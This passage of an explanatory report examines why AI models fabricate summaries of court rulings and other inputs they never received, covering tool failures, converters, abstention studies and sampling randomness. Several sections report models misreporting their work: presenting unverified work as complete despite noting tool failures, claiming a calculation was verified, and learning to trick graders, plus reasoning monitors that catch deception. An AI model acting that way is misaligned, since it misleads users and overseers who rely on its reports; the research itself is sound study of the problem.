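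The nine faults affected different tools and tasks, so the researchers also ran a comparison that kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result and 16 percent with an explicit denial.

Kaynar and colleagues call it "silent ingestion" when an agent accepts damaged data at first sight and bases its answer on it. When data came back incomplete or malformed, the agents repeated the affected request at most once in 91 percent of runs. Telling them never to invent unavailable data reduced fabrication after permission denials from 15 to 6 percent but did not help with partial data, since an agent can follow that instruction only if it notices that something is missing. Overall fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent when the researchers stopped the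 agents from reasoning before each step. A monitor that combined a stronger model with automatic checks of answers against tool outputs reduced it from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

### Why the two studies disagree

At first sight the studies contradict each other on two points:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies in Sethi and colleagues | Fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated or partial data | 3.5% | 38.3% |
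| Corrupted or malformed data | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| Timeout | 0% | 14.7% |
| Server error, or denied permission | 0% | 15.3% |

The studies disagree about incomplete data largely because their tools returned different kinds of results. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the one value the question asked for, so the gap was easy to see. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the incomplete result could look complete, and the agent could calculate an answer from it. The agent that reported $32,000 was wrong because it treated half the table as the whole, though it invented none of the figures it added up.

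Explicit errors led to no dishonest replies in Sethi and colleagues' study but some fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues', and here the difference in tasks matters more. In the first study, the model had no other way to get the missing value, so reporting the failure was the obvious way to finish. In the second, agents had eight tools, up to 20 steps and another way to reach the answer, so they could carry on after an error. Some of their wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes made while trying that other way, but Kaynar and colleagues still counted them as fabrication.

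In the controlled comparison, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after an explicit denial, but Llama 3.1 8B did in 33 percent of runs, almost as often as with partial data. DeepSeek-V4's zero rate on simple lookups therefore doesn't mean that an error message will always prevent fabrication.

An incomplete ruling does not always look incomplete. A judgment that stops mid-sentence on page 12 is visibly unfinished, but a free preview might end neatly after the facts and the parties' arguments, just before the court's decision. A model could then summarise the facts correctly and guess the holding. A reader who checked the names and dates would find them correct and might trust the rest, so a fragment may be more dangerous than a blank file.

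### What file converters leave out

Converting a file can also produce a fragment without warning. A chatbot's software usually extracts the text of a Word document with a converter, and the result can differ from what a person sees in Word. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, placed marked text in different parts of test documents and checked which marks appeared in the extracted text. All six Word converters tested lost some visible text. Two, python-docx and unstructured, dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

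In a sample of 1,000 Word files from public collections, Li found text in the footers of 56 percent, the headers of 24 percent, the footnotes of 13 percent and the text boxes of 12 percent. The sample wasn't made up of court rulings, but rulings use the same features. A header may contain the case number, and judges often use footnotes to cite authority or limit what they have decided. A summary written without this text could get the outcome right but miss an important exception to it.

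Li's measurements cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, while many courts publish rulings as PDFs, though these may originally have been Word files. The National Archives typically receives judgments in Word, converts them to other formats, and warns that the conversion can cause minor formatting problems.

These losses probably explain few wholly invented summaries, because most of the judgment still reaches the model. They matter more for errors of detail, which are harder to notice.

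### What better error messages would not fix

Unreported loading failures can't explain the summaries that chatbots invent without using any tool. ChatGPT invented the *Varghese* decision from Steven Schwartz's requests alone, and Dahl and colleagues gave the models they tested in 2024 only case names and citations. The software had no failed file or link to report, so the explanation must lie in the models themselves.

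Some of the strongest models answer even when a tool reports that it found nothing. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave agents 557 factual questions and a Wikipedia search tool, after removing the passages that contained the answers. Normally the tool returned irrelevant passages, as real search engines tend to. In another condition, it returned a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the information might not be in the index.

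A message saying that the ruling had failed to load raised the average abstention rate of two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, from 23 to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 28 to 57 percent. But two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, abstained 3.2 percent of the time with the message and 1.4 percent without it. They answered from memory instead and were right on 39 percent of the questions. About 43 percent of their answers were wrong or hedged, although the automatic scoring probably overstated the errors.

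The wording of the message mattered for the models that responded to it. Adding a suggestion to try another search or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's abstention to about 81 percent. A mild warning above the irrelevant passages raised average abstention for Haiku and Qwen3-8B only from 21 to 24 percent. If the same holds for documents, a chatbot's software should withhold a page of garbled text and report that the file could not be read, rather than pass the text on with a note that it may be unreliable.

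The difference from Sethi and colleagues' zero percent probably comes from the questions. Large models can answer many questions about facts in Wikipedia from their training, but not questions about the balance of a fictional account. Court rulings span the same range, from *Brown v. Board of Education* to the unpublished decisions of local courts. Chandradevan and colleagues scored answers as correct, wrong or abstaining, so their results don't show how often the models disclosed that the search had failed.

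Search-R1, one of the agents tested, is a small model trained with rewards for correct answers, and it almost never abstained. In 72 percent of its wrong answers after the tool reported finding nothing, its reasoning described a finding it never received. In one case it wrote "I found out that" after four consecutive failed searches. Its training never rewarded it for answering "unknown", so this behavior fits the argument about scoring better than the argument about missing error messages.

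*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) argues that researchers should test the whole chain, from the model through the connecting software to the outside service, instead of assuming that one part is at fault. That seems right for unread rulings. To find out how much each part contributes, researchers could upload the same rulings as readable files, blank files and fragments, with and without an explicit error, and compare the summaries. They would need both famous and obscure cases, because an error message may stop a model from inventing a ruling it never learned about but not from reciting one it remembers.

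## Whether the model can tell that it has no text in front of it

Models often write about documents they never received, and people who study this describe it in three incompatible ways. Some call it an honest error, because the model processes the request as though the document were there. Others call it a false report, in which the model registers that the document is missing but writes as if it had read it. Some philosophers think it is neither, because a language model produces plausible text regardless of whether it is true.

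A model can register that a text is missing without being conscious of anything. A context with a forty-page judgment always produces different activations from one without it, but the model can tell that the judgment is missing only if its later processing uses that difference as a sign of a gap, for example by writing "the file is empty" in its reasoning. This affects the remedy, because a clearer label on a blank file should correct the error if the model hasn't registered the gap, but would do little if the model already has that information and leaves it out of its reply.

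Most of the experiments on this question removed images from questions about images, and none used court rulings.

### The case for a false report

OpenAI treats confident answers about missing images as deception. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In one test, OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. The older reasoning model o3 gave deceptive replies 87 percent of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time.

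OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to describe material it has noticed is missing. The model may learn to trick fallible graders even when its own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because a successful trick earns a high reward. This goes beyond Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing. A student who guesses on an exam doesn't know the answer, but a model that describes a chart after noting its absence is misreporting what it correctly noticed.

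The best evidence for this view comes from reasoning models, because researchers can compare their reasoning with their replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks. An automated monitor tried to detect dishonest behaviour from the model's reasoning alone, and OpenAI reviewed cases it had missed. In those cases, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had noted in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, but it often treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it. Its final reply could still present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

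These cases may be unusual, since OpenAI reviewed only those the monitor missed and gives no rate for the pattern. But they are hard to call honest errors when the reasoning contains the correct information and the reply contradicts it. OpenAI also reports that, during its own use of Sol, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. The script had only assigned the expected value, and OpenAI's monitor concluded that the model knew it had not done the calculation.

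Other results suggest that models can detect a missing input quite easily. GPT-5's low rate came after OpenAI removed important content from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped giving dishonest replies once it had to write a line stating whether the retrieval had worked. But this requirement may have made the model look for a failure it would otherwise have missed. The result shows that the model could detect the failure, but not that it had done so in its earlier dishonest replies.

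### What the deception figures count

The results for missing images are weaker evidence of deception than the test's name suggests. OpenAI says in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, that the test measures whether the model attempts an answer. A model that overlooks the missing image would get the same score as one that notices and bluffs.

The two cards give these rates for the reasoning versions of each model:

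| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Missing chart, format not specified | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Browsing tool that returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The jump from 9 percent for GPT-5 to 34 percent for GPT-5.1 may partly reflect changes to the test, because the figures come from different cards. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable, and GPT-5.2 did clearly worse. OpenAI found that some prompts had strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the required format instead of abstaining.

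That explains only part of the increase. With lenient requirements, GPT-5.2 still answered 54 percent of the questions, versus 34.1 percent for GPT-5.1. A strict format also doesn't force a model to invent an answer, since GPT-5.1 did so about equally often under both formats. Strict formats can have the same effect in requests about rulings, such as when a user asks for "the holding only, in one sentence" or legal software requires a value in every field of a form.

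By contrast, OpenAI's estimate of deception in real conversations fell from 7.7 percent of GPT-5.1's replies to 1.6 percent of GPT-5.2's. This estimate comes from monitors that check the model's reasoning, so it is closer to the company's definition of deception. The two measures may have diverged because missing images are rare in ordinary use, or because many inventions leave no sign of concealment in the reasoning. The monitors also make mistakes. In test conversations for the GPT-5 card, OpenAI estimated that 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84 percent of the deceptive replies.

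OpenAI has not repeated the missing-image test in every later card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card use a different method: the new model rewrites the last reply in past conversations, and an automatic grader labels the result. OpenAI uses this method to predict that Sol will conceal uncertainty about 10 percent less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30 percent less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update, says that Sol makes about 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. This figure doesn't measure whether a model notices that it has no ruling to read.

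### The case for an honest error

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" for a confident description of an image the user never supplied. They distinguish this from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model understands what it has been given but makes up a detail, such as a citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model starts from what they call a "false epistemic frame". It assumes an input exists and bases the rest of its reply on that assumption.

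The same distinction applies to rulings. A model that has the judgment in its context and gets the date wrong has invented a detail. If the uploaded PDF contained no readable text and the model describes the court's reasoning "in the attached judgment", it has assumed an input it never received. When the request gives only a case name, the reply is a mirage only if it claims to report what the text says.

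Asadi and colleagues wrote a benchmark called Phantom-0 to measure mirages. It has 200 questions in 20 categories, including medicine, geography and handwriting. Each question is about an image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but no image is attached. The only instruction they added was "Answer based on the image", which they used when a question would also have made sense without one. They used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

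The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average they produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time, and newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality.

Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. When instructed to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced them 90 to 100 percent of the time. Models detected missing images more often in the ordinary chat apps than through the companies' programming interfaces, perhaps because the apps have extra safeguards. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels.

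The effect of the attachment line is good evidence for the error view, because the line falsely indicates that an image exists, which would mislead a model that relies on cues in its context. Legal documents can create a similar cue. When a scan produces no text, the software may still show the model a file name such as *Harlow_v_Westmoor_judgment.pdf*, which suggests that the judgment is there. The effect of the instruction about visual evidence is more ambiguous. The instruction implies that an image exists, but it also pressures the model to describe one, so its effect is consistent with a false report as well.

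### What happens when the model is told to guess

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage is more than a guess. They gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without the images, using two kinds of prompt. In "mirage mode", they didn't mention that the image was missing. In "guess mode", they told the model that the image had been removed and instructed it to make its best guess and give its reason.

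Mirage mode was surprisingly accurate. The table compares it with GPT-5.1's results when it had the images:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with images | Accuracy in mirage mode | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |

In guess mode, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better in mirage mode in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. According to the researchers, this suggests that a model told that the image is missing reasons cautiously from the words of the question, while a model that proceeds as if the image were there also picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark.

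This is an argument against the false-report view. If GPT-5.1 had already registered that the image was missing and was hiding the fact, telling it so would have added no information, and its accuracy should have stayed about the same. But the instruction also told the model to guess and to explain its choice, and either request could have changed its answers. A better comparison would change only whether the model is told that the image is missing.

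Some of the accuracy in mirage mode may come from memory. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two of the benchmarks when the prompt named MicroVQA, which suggests that models had learned patterns from the published datasets or seen some of the questions in training. A model can likewise summarize a famous ruling accurately from memory, even if the uploaded file was blank.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that mirages come from how developers train models on images. During training, a model gets an image and a question and has to produce the right answer. If it can often answer from the question alone, it can learn to ignore the image. The researchers did not examine any model's activations, and they describe this explanation as an inference.

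### What internal states reveal

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They wanted to know whether a model that does receive an image sometimes answers without using it. This can't be seen from the reply alone, so they had to label replies indirectly.

They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in very similar words, on the theory that the image had made no difference. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer or was uncertain. They left out all other cases. They also reworded each question four times to find pairs in which almost the same question about the same image led to different labels.

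The researchers then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict the label. On the paired questions from three benchmarks, the probes were right 57 to 81 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 45 to 67 percent. The activations therefore contain some information that is not obvious from the text, although for one model and benchmark the best single-layer probe scored 68 percent, barely above the text classifier's 66.7.

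The highest figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many attention components by their accuracy on the test questions. Another set of probes, trained on the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, reached 71 to 97 percent. These probes have a built-in advantage, because the label depends on how similar the two replies are, and similar replies tend to produce similar activations.

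The label is also only a proxy, because two replies can match either when the model ignored the image or when it examined the image and found what the question had led it to expect. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain errors and that their evidence is correlational. The study also doesn't directly test whether a model notices a missing image, since the main probes read activations with the image present.

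The most useful idea for unread rulings is their hypothesis that mirages come in two kinds. In a "spurious image" mirage, the model builds an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from it. In a "textual bias" mirage, it answers from the words of the question and never represents an image at all. To estimate how much the words help, the researchers compared the model's probability for the right answer $a^*$ when given the question $Q$ with its probability when given only the prompt "What is the answer?", written $Q_\emptyset$:

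$$\text{PHI}=\log p(a^*\mid Q)-\log p(a^*\mid Q_\emptyset).$$

A positive value means that the question alone makes the right answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. The VQA-RAD questions contained few clues to the answer, yet the model often answered in much the same way without the image. The researchers think it had imagined a scan.

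This fits their hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Training separate probes on questions that a person would need the image to answer and questions that a person could answer without it did not improve accuracy. To establish the hypothesis, they would have to alter the suspected representations and see whether the replies change.

If a model represents a judgment it never received and reports its contents, it is making an honest error. If it instead continues the words of the request without representing any document, it looks more like the speaker some philosophers describe, who is indifferent to the truth.

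### The case for indifference

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024) that "bullshit" is a better word for ChatGPT's false statements than "error" or "lie". They took the term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which describes a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it.

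The Glasgow philosophers argue that a language model's task is to produce text that resembles human writing, not to describe the world. The model writes true and false sentences by the same process. They therefore object to the word "hallucination", which suggests that the system normally perceives the world correctly and sometimes malfunctions.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" responds to the objection that a program has no attitudes, and so can't be indifferent, by separating two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, while "hard" bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it makes sense to attribute intentions to it.

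Their argument fits the *Varghese* texts and ChatGPT's later assurances that the case was real well. It is less convincing for models that developers have trained to abstain. GPT-5's reasoning version attempted far fewer answers about missing charts than o3, so the absence of the chart strongly affected what it wrote. The philosophers could reply that training has only made "I can't see the chart" the expected text when the chart is missing. But if that counts as indifference, no behaviour could show that a model was not indifferent, and the claim would be about the nature of language models rather than why they invent summaries.

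The soft version may also be too broad. A pocket calculator has no concern for the truth, yet nobody would call its sums bullshit, because its makers designed it to add correctly. The philosophers can answer that developers design language models for a different purpose. That fairly described pretraining, but post-training now includes rewards for accuracy and for admitting failure, so the purpose varies with the training.

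The view is easier to test as a claim about how much a signal of ignorance affects the reply. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2 2B's activations marked invented names as fake, but this had little effect on its replies. Calling this indifference seems reasonable and requires no claim about what the model intends.

### What developers ask of their models

Fabricated summaries break developers' written rules whichever of the three views is correct. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. A model that has no ruling to read and little memory of the case should therefore say so rather than risk inventing a summary.

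Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and should not express more confidence than it has. It also should not create false impressions, whether through false statements, misleading framing or implication. By that standard, presenting a summary from memory as a reading of the user's file would be wrong even if every fact in it were correct.

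These documents describe only how developers want models to behave. When GPT-5.2 was asked about a chart it had never received, it followed the user's formatting instruction and returned a number instead of abstaining. OpenAI lists prioritizing instructions over other aims as an unresolved trade-off. For a legal form, a short exception in the prompt, such as "write 'no text' if the file is blank", would remove the conflict.

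### How to tell the three views apart for court rulings

Researchers could test the three views by uploading judgments as files that contain no readable text. The views lead to different predictions:

| Test | Honest error | False report | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning | It treats the judgment as present | It notes the missing text, but the reply hides this | It never considers whether the text is there |
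| Tell the model that the file is blank | Fabricated summaries nearly stop | Little change, since the model already had this information | Depends on whether training linked such messages to abstention |
| Say that someone will compare the summary with the judgment | Little change | Fewer fabricated summaries | Little change |
| Look for a sign of missing text in the activations | Absent while the model invents | Present while the model invents | Perhaps present, but with little effect on the reply |

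The search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues resembles the second test. The small Qwen models responded strongly to the message that the search had found nothing, which is consistent with an honest error. The two Claude models that mostly answered anyway may have openly relied on memory, in which case their replies were not false reports. A test with rulings would have to record the source given in each reply as well as whether the facts are right.

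The threat of a check might make any model more cautious, so researchers should also give the same warning with readable files. If the warning leads the model to hedge about a judgment it can read in full, the change is weak evidence of concealment. Reading the model's reasoning can also miss information that the model uses but never writes down.

Judgments issued after the model's training ended would be best, because the model could not summarize them accurately from memory. The researchers should use both neutral file names and names that identify the parties, and ask for both a free summary and a one-sentence holding. If fabricated summaries were common only when the file name identified the parties, misleading cues would be the likely cause. If they were common only when the model was asked for a one-sentence holding, it would probably be following the instruction instead of saying that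 it had nothing to read.

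## Why the summary changes when the question is repeated

A model asked twice to summarise a ruling it cannot read may give a different outcome, judge and facts the second time. Chance enters at several points between the request and the reply, and it has more effect when the model has no text to summarise. Some researchers use this variation to detect invented answers, but others have found that many invented answers stay the same every time. Nobody appears to have measured how much repeated summaries differ when a real ruling fails to load. The evidence comes from general factual questions and from legal tasks, and in most of the legal tasks the model was given the facts.

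### Sampling and temperature

Before the software picks a token, the model gives every candidate a score. A formula called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly the formula favours the highest score. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

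The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. Suppose a summary so far ends with "The appeal was" and only two candidates for the next word matter: "dismissed", with a score of 2, and "allowed", with a score of 1.

| Temperature | "dismissed" | "allowed" | Chance that two summaries disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
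| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |

At a temperature of 1, someone who sends the same request twice gets opposite outcomes about two times in five. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero. Instead, the software takes the token with the highest score, and in theory the reply is always the same. Chatbots normally run at a higher temperature, which *Large Legal Fictions* calls the default for systems such as ChatGPT, since people often use them to get varied and creative replies.

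### How an early word affects the rest

Each word the model picks influences the ones that follow. After "dismissed", a likely continuation is that the claimant had missed a deadline, while "allowed" is likely to be followed by a reason for the opposite result, perhaps that the lower-court judge had misread a statute. Two summaries that at first differ by a single word can therefore end up giving different grounds and different facts, each consistent with its own outcome.

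Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call this tendency to elaborate on a false start "snowballing". The early word doesn't control everything that follows. In the invented *Varghese* opinion, for example, the plaintiff changed partway through. But because of snowballing, the number of differences between two summaries is a poor guide to how many random choices caused them.

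Two runs of a reasoning model can also diverge before the reply begins. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that tiny differences in the first reasoning tokens can lead to quite different chains of reasoning. A user who sees only the final summary would not know where the runs diverged.

### Changes in the request, the model and the search

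Two requests that look the same to the user may differ in ways that affect the reply. If the user asks again in the same conversation, the first summary is already in the context, and the model can repeat it or build on it. Asking again there is therefore a poor check on the first answer. In a new conversation, the model doesn't have the first summary to draw on.

Small changes of format can also matter, though their effects are hard to separate from chance. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on questions about contracts whose text they were given. Changing how much output the prompt asked for altered 7 of 90 labels from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and changing the order of the output altered 5. But repeating a prompt unchanged also altered 6 of 90 labels in one comparison and 9 in another. For the small model Qwen-3.5-4B, one of the format changes altered 15 of 90 labels. A user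 who rewords a request and gets a new summary can't tell from one attempt whether the wording caused the difference.

Companies also replace the model behind a chatbot. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, meaning that the case didn't exist or the citation belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. Someone who repeats a question after a few months may be asking a model that is much more or less likely to invent an answer. Even the same openly available model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) attributes this to differences in how the companies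 format prompts, compress the model and run it.

A search may also succeed once and fail the next time. The model writes its own search queries, usually with some randomness, and a legal database may recognise one form of a citation but not another. Of the 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 confirmed 40 by other routes, such as a court docket or a later opinion that cited the same case. It searched for another 33 without reaching a conclusion. Liu and colleagues ran the agent at a temperature of 0.8, so it could have searched differently on a second attempt, but they didn't measure this. Outside conditions also change; for example, a website may block an address that has sent too many requests.

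When a question is asked twice and the search for the decision succeeds only once, one summary may be accurate and the other invented. The difference between them is then not evidence against the accurate one, and the user needs to know which reply came from the text.

### Differences at temperature zero

Rounding can make replies differ even when the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

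The order of the additions changes with the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. A busy server forms larger batches than a quiet one, and the software then splits up the sums differently. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores behind a user's reply, although none of their text gets into it. Many people had assumed that the order varied because the processors in a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times. Horace He rejected this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. He repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

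Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

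Rounding changes a reply only where two candidates have almost the same score. This fits the finding in *Verifying LLM Inference* that replies to repeated requests to OpenAI's service, with a fixed random seed (the starting number for the software's random choices), diverged rarely and at few positions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed removes the randomness of sampling but not the effects of rounding. Developers who want identical replies need both a fixed seed and software whose output doesn't depend on batch size.

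Making output reproducible may not require slowing down every request. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a system that generates text normally, then checks it and rolls back where necessary. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need reproducible output.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same rounding also shifts probabilities at higher temperatures. In an ordinary chatbot, though, random sampling probably causes much more variation.

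### Why an unread ruling leaves more room for variation

If the context contains the sentence "we dismiss this appeal", the model should score "dismissed" far above "allowed". Suppose the text widens the gap in the earlier example from 1 to 8. At a temperature of 1, "dismissed" then has a probability of 99.97 percent, and two summaries give different outcomes in about 0.07 percent of pairs, compared with 39 percent without the text.

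The gap grows over a whole summary. If a summary involves ten such choices, each independent of the others, two summaries match on all ten about 99 percent of the time with the text and less than 1 percent of the time without it. Real choices are linked, because an early word constrains later ones, but only a few of the many plausible stories that fit a case name also fit the full judgment. Near ties should also be more common without the text, so rounding has more chances to change the reply.

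*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors "transient" when a model lacks knowledge of a subject and gives a different answer each time. Researchers can produce errors by withholding the source. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) left out the passages that accompany some standard reading questions, because with them the models were right too often for a useful study of invention. The questions covered trivia, biology and other general subjects, not court rulings.

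A model's output can vary between runs even when it has the text of the decision. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), researchers gave a model 50 court judgments and asked it to list the legal issues in each, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. The lists from two runs overlapped with an F1 score of 78.3 percent, which means that if each run found ten issues, about eight would be the same. The runs agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with human experts.

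The passage a model cites can also change more often than its answer. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) sent 70 prompts to commercial AI services five times each. One service changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited a different passage on 23. A lawyer who repeats a request about a judgment that has loaded properly may therefore get the same holding with different supporting passages. Changes in emphasis are weak evidence that the judgment failed to load, but a change in who won is stronger evidence because a judgment normally states its outcome plainly.

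### Unstable answers to hard legal questions

Models can give different answers about who should win a case even when the prompt includes all the facts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. The researchers asked three models which party should prevail, 20 times per question, at temperature zero. They counted a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

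| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The strict definition may overstate how unstable GPT-4o and Gemini are in use, since many of their unstable questions had only one or two stray answers. The researchers also tried o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on only 14 (28 percent), even though OpenAI had fixed its temperature at 1. Instability was mostly specific to individual models, though 24 questions were unstable for all three main models, compared with about 11 or 12 expected by chance.

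A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same arguments differently, for example on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary. Judges had split on the same cases, so the changed answers here suggest hard questions rather than invented facts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that to predict the winner, a model must consider every issue in a case, which is harder than interpreting a single term.

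The last column of the table is at least as important for anyone who relies on repetition. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine questions in ten, but it agreed with the court only slightly more often than chance. High agreement isn't a reasonable expectation on cases that divided the judges, but a lawyer who asked Claude the same question 20 times would usually have seen 20 matching answers and learned very little about how the court ruled.

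These models are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the 500 questions on models from 2026, but newer models evidently still vary when a request is repeated. The closest recent legal evidence is the contract test in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, which found some disagreement between answers to identical requests. Outside law, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts ten times each through two versions of a system that checks code for security flaws. With Claude Opus 4.8, an average of about 83 percent of a prompt's runs reached the most common verdict. All ten runs agreed for only 7 prompts in one version and 11 in the other.

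### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues argue that variation between answers to the same question can reveal one kind of invented answer. They use "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on something irrelevant such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, although the instructions were identical.

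Their measure, *semantic entropy*, compares what several answers mean and ignores differences in phrasing. The method samples several answers to one question, usually ten, and a language model sorts them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the probability $p_c$ of a meaning $c$ is the share of answers in its group, and the entropy is

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c .$$

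Suppose a chatbot writes ten summaries of an unread ruling. Four report that the court dismissed the appeal because it was late, three that the court found no negligence, two that the court allowed the appeal, and one that it ordered a new trial. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$\text{SE}\approx0.367+0.361+0.322+0.230=1.28 \text{ nats},$$

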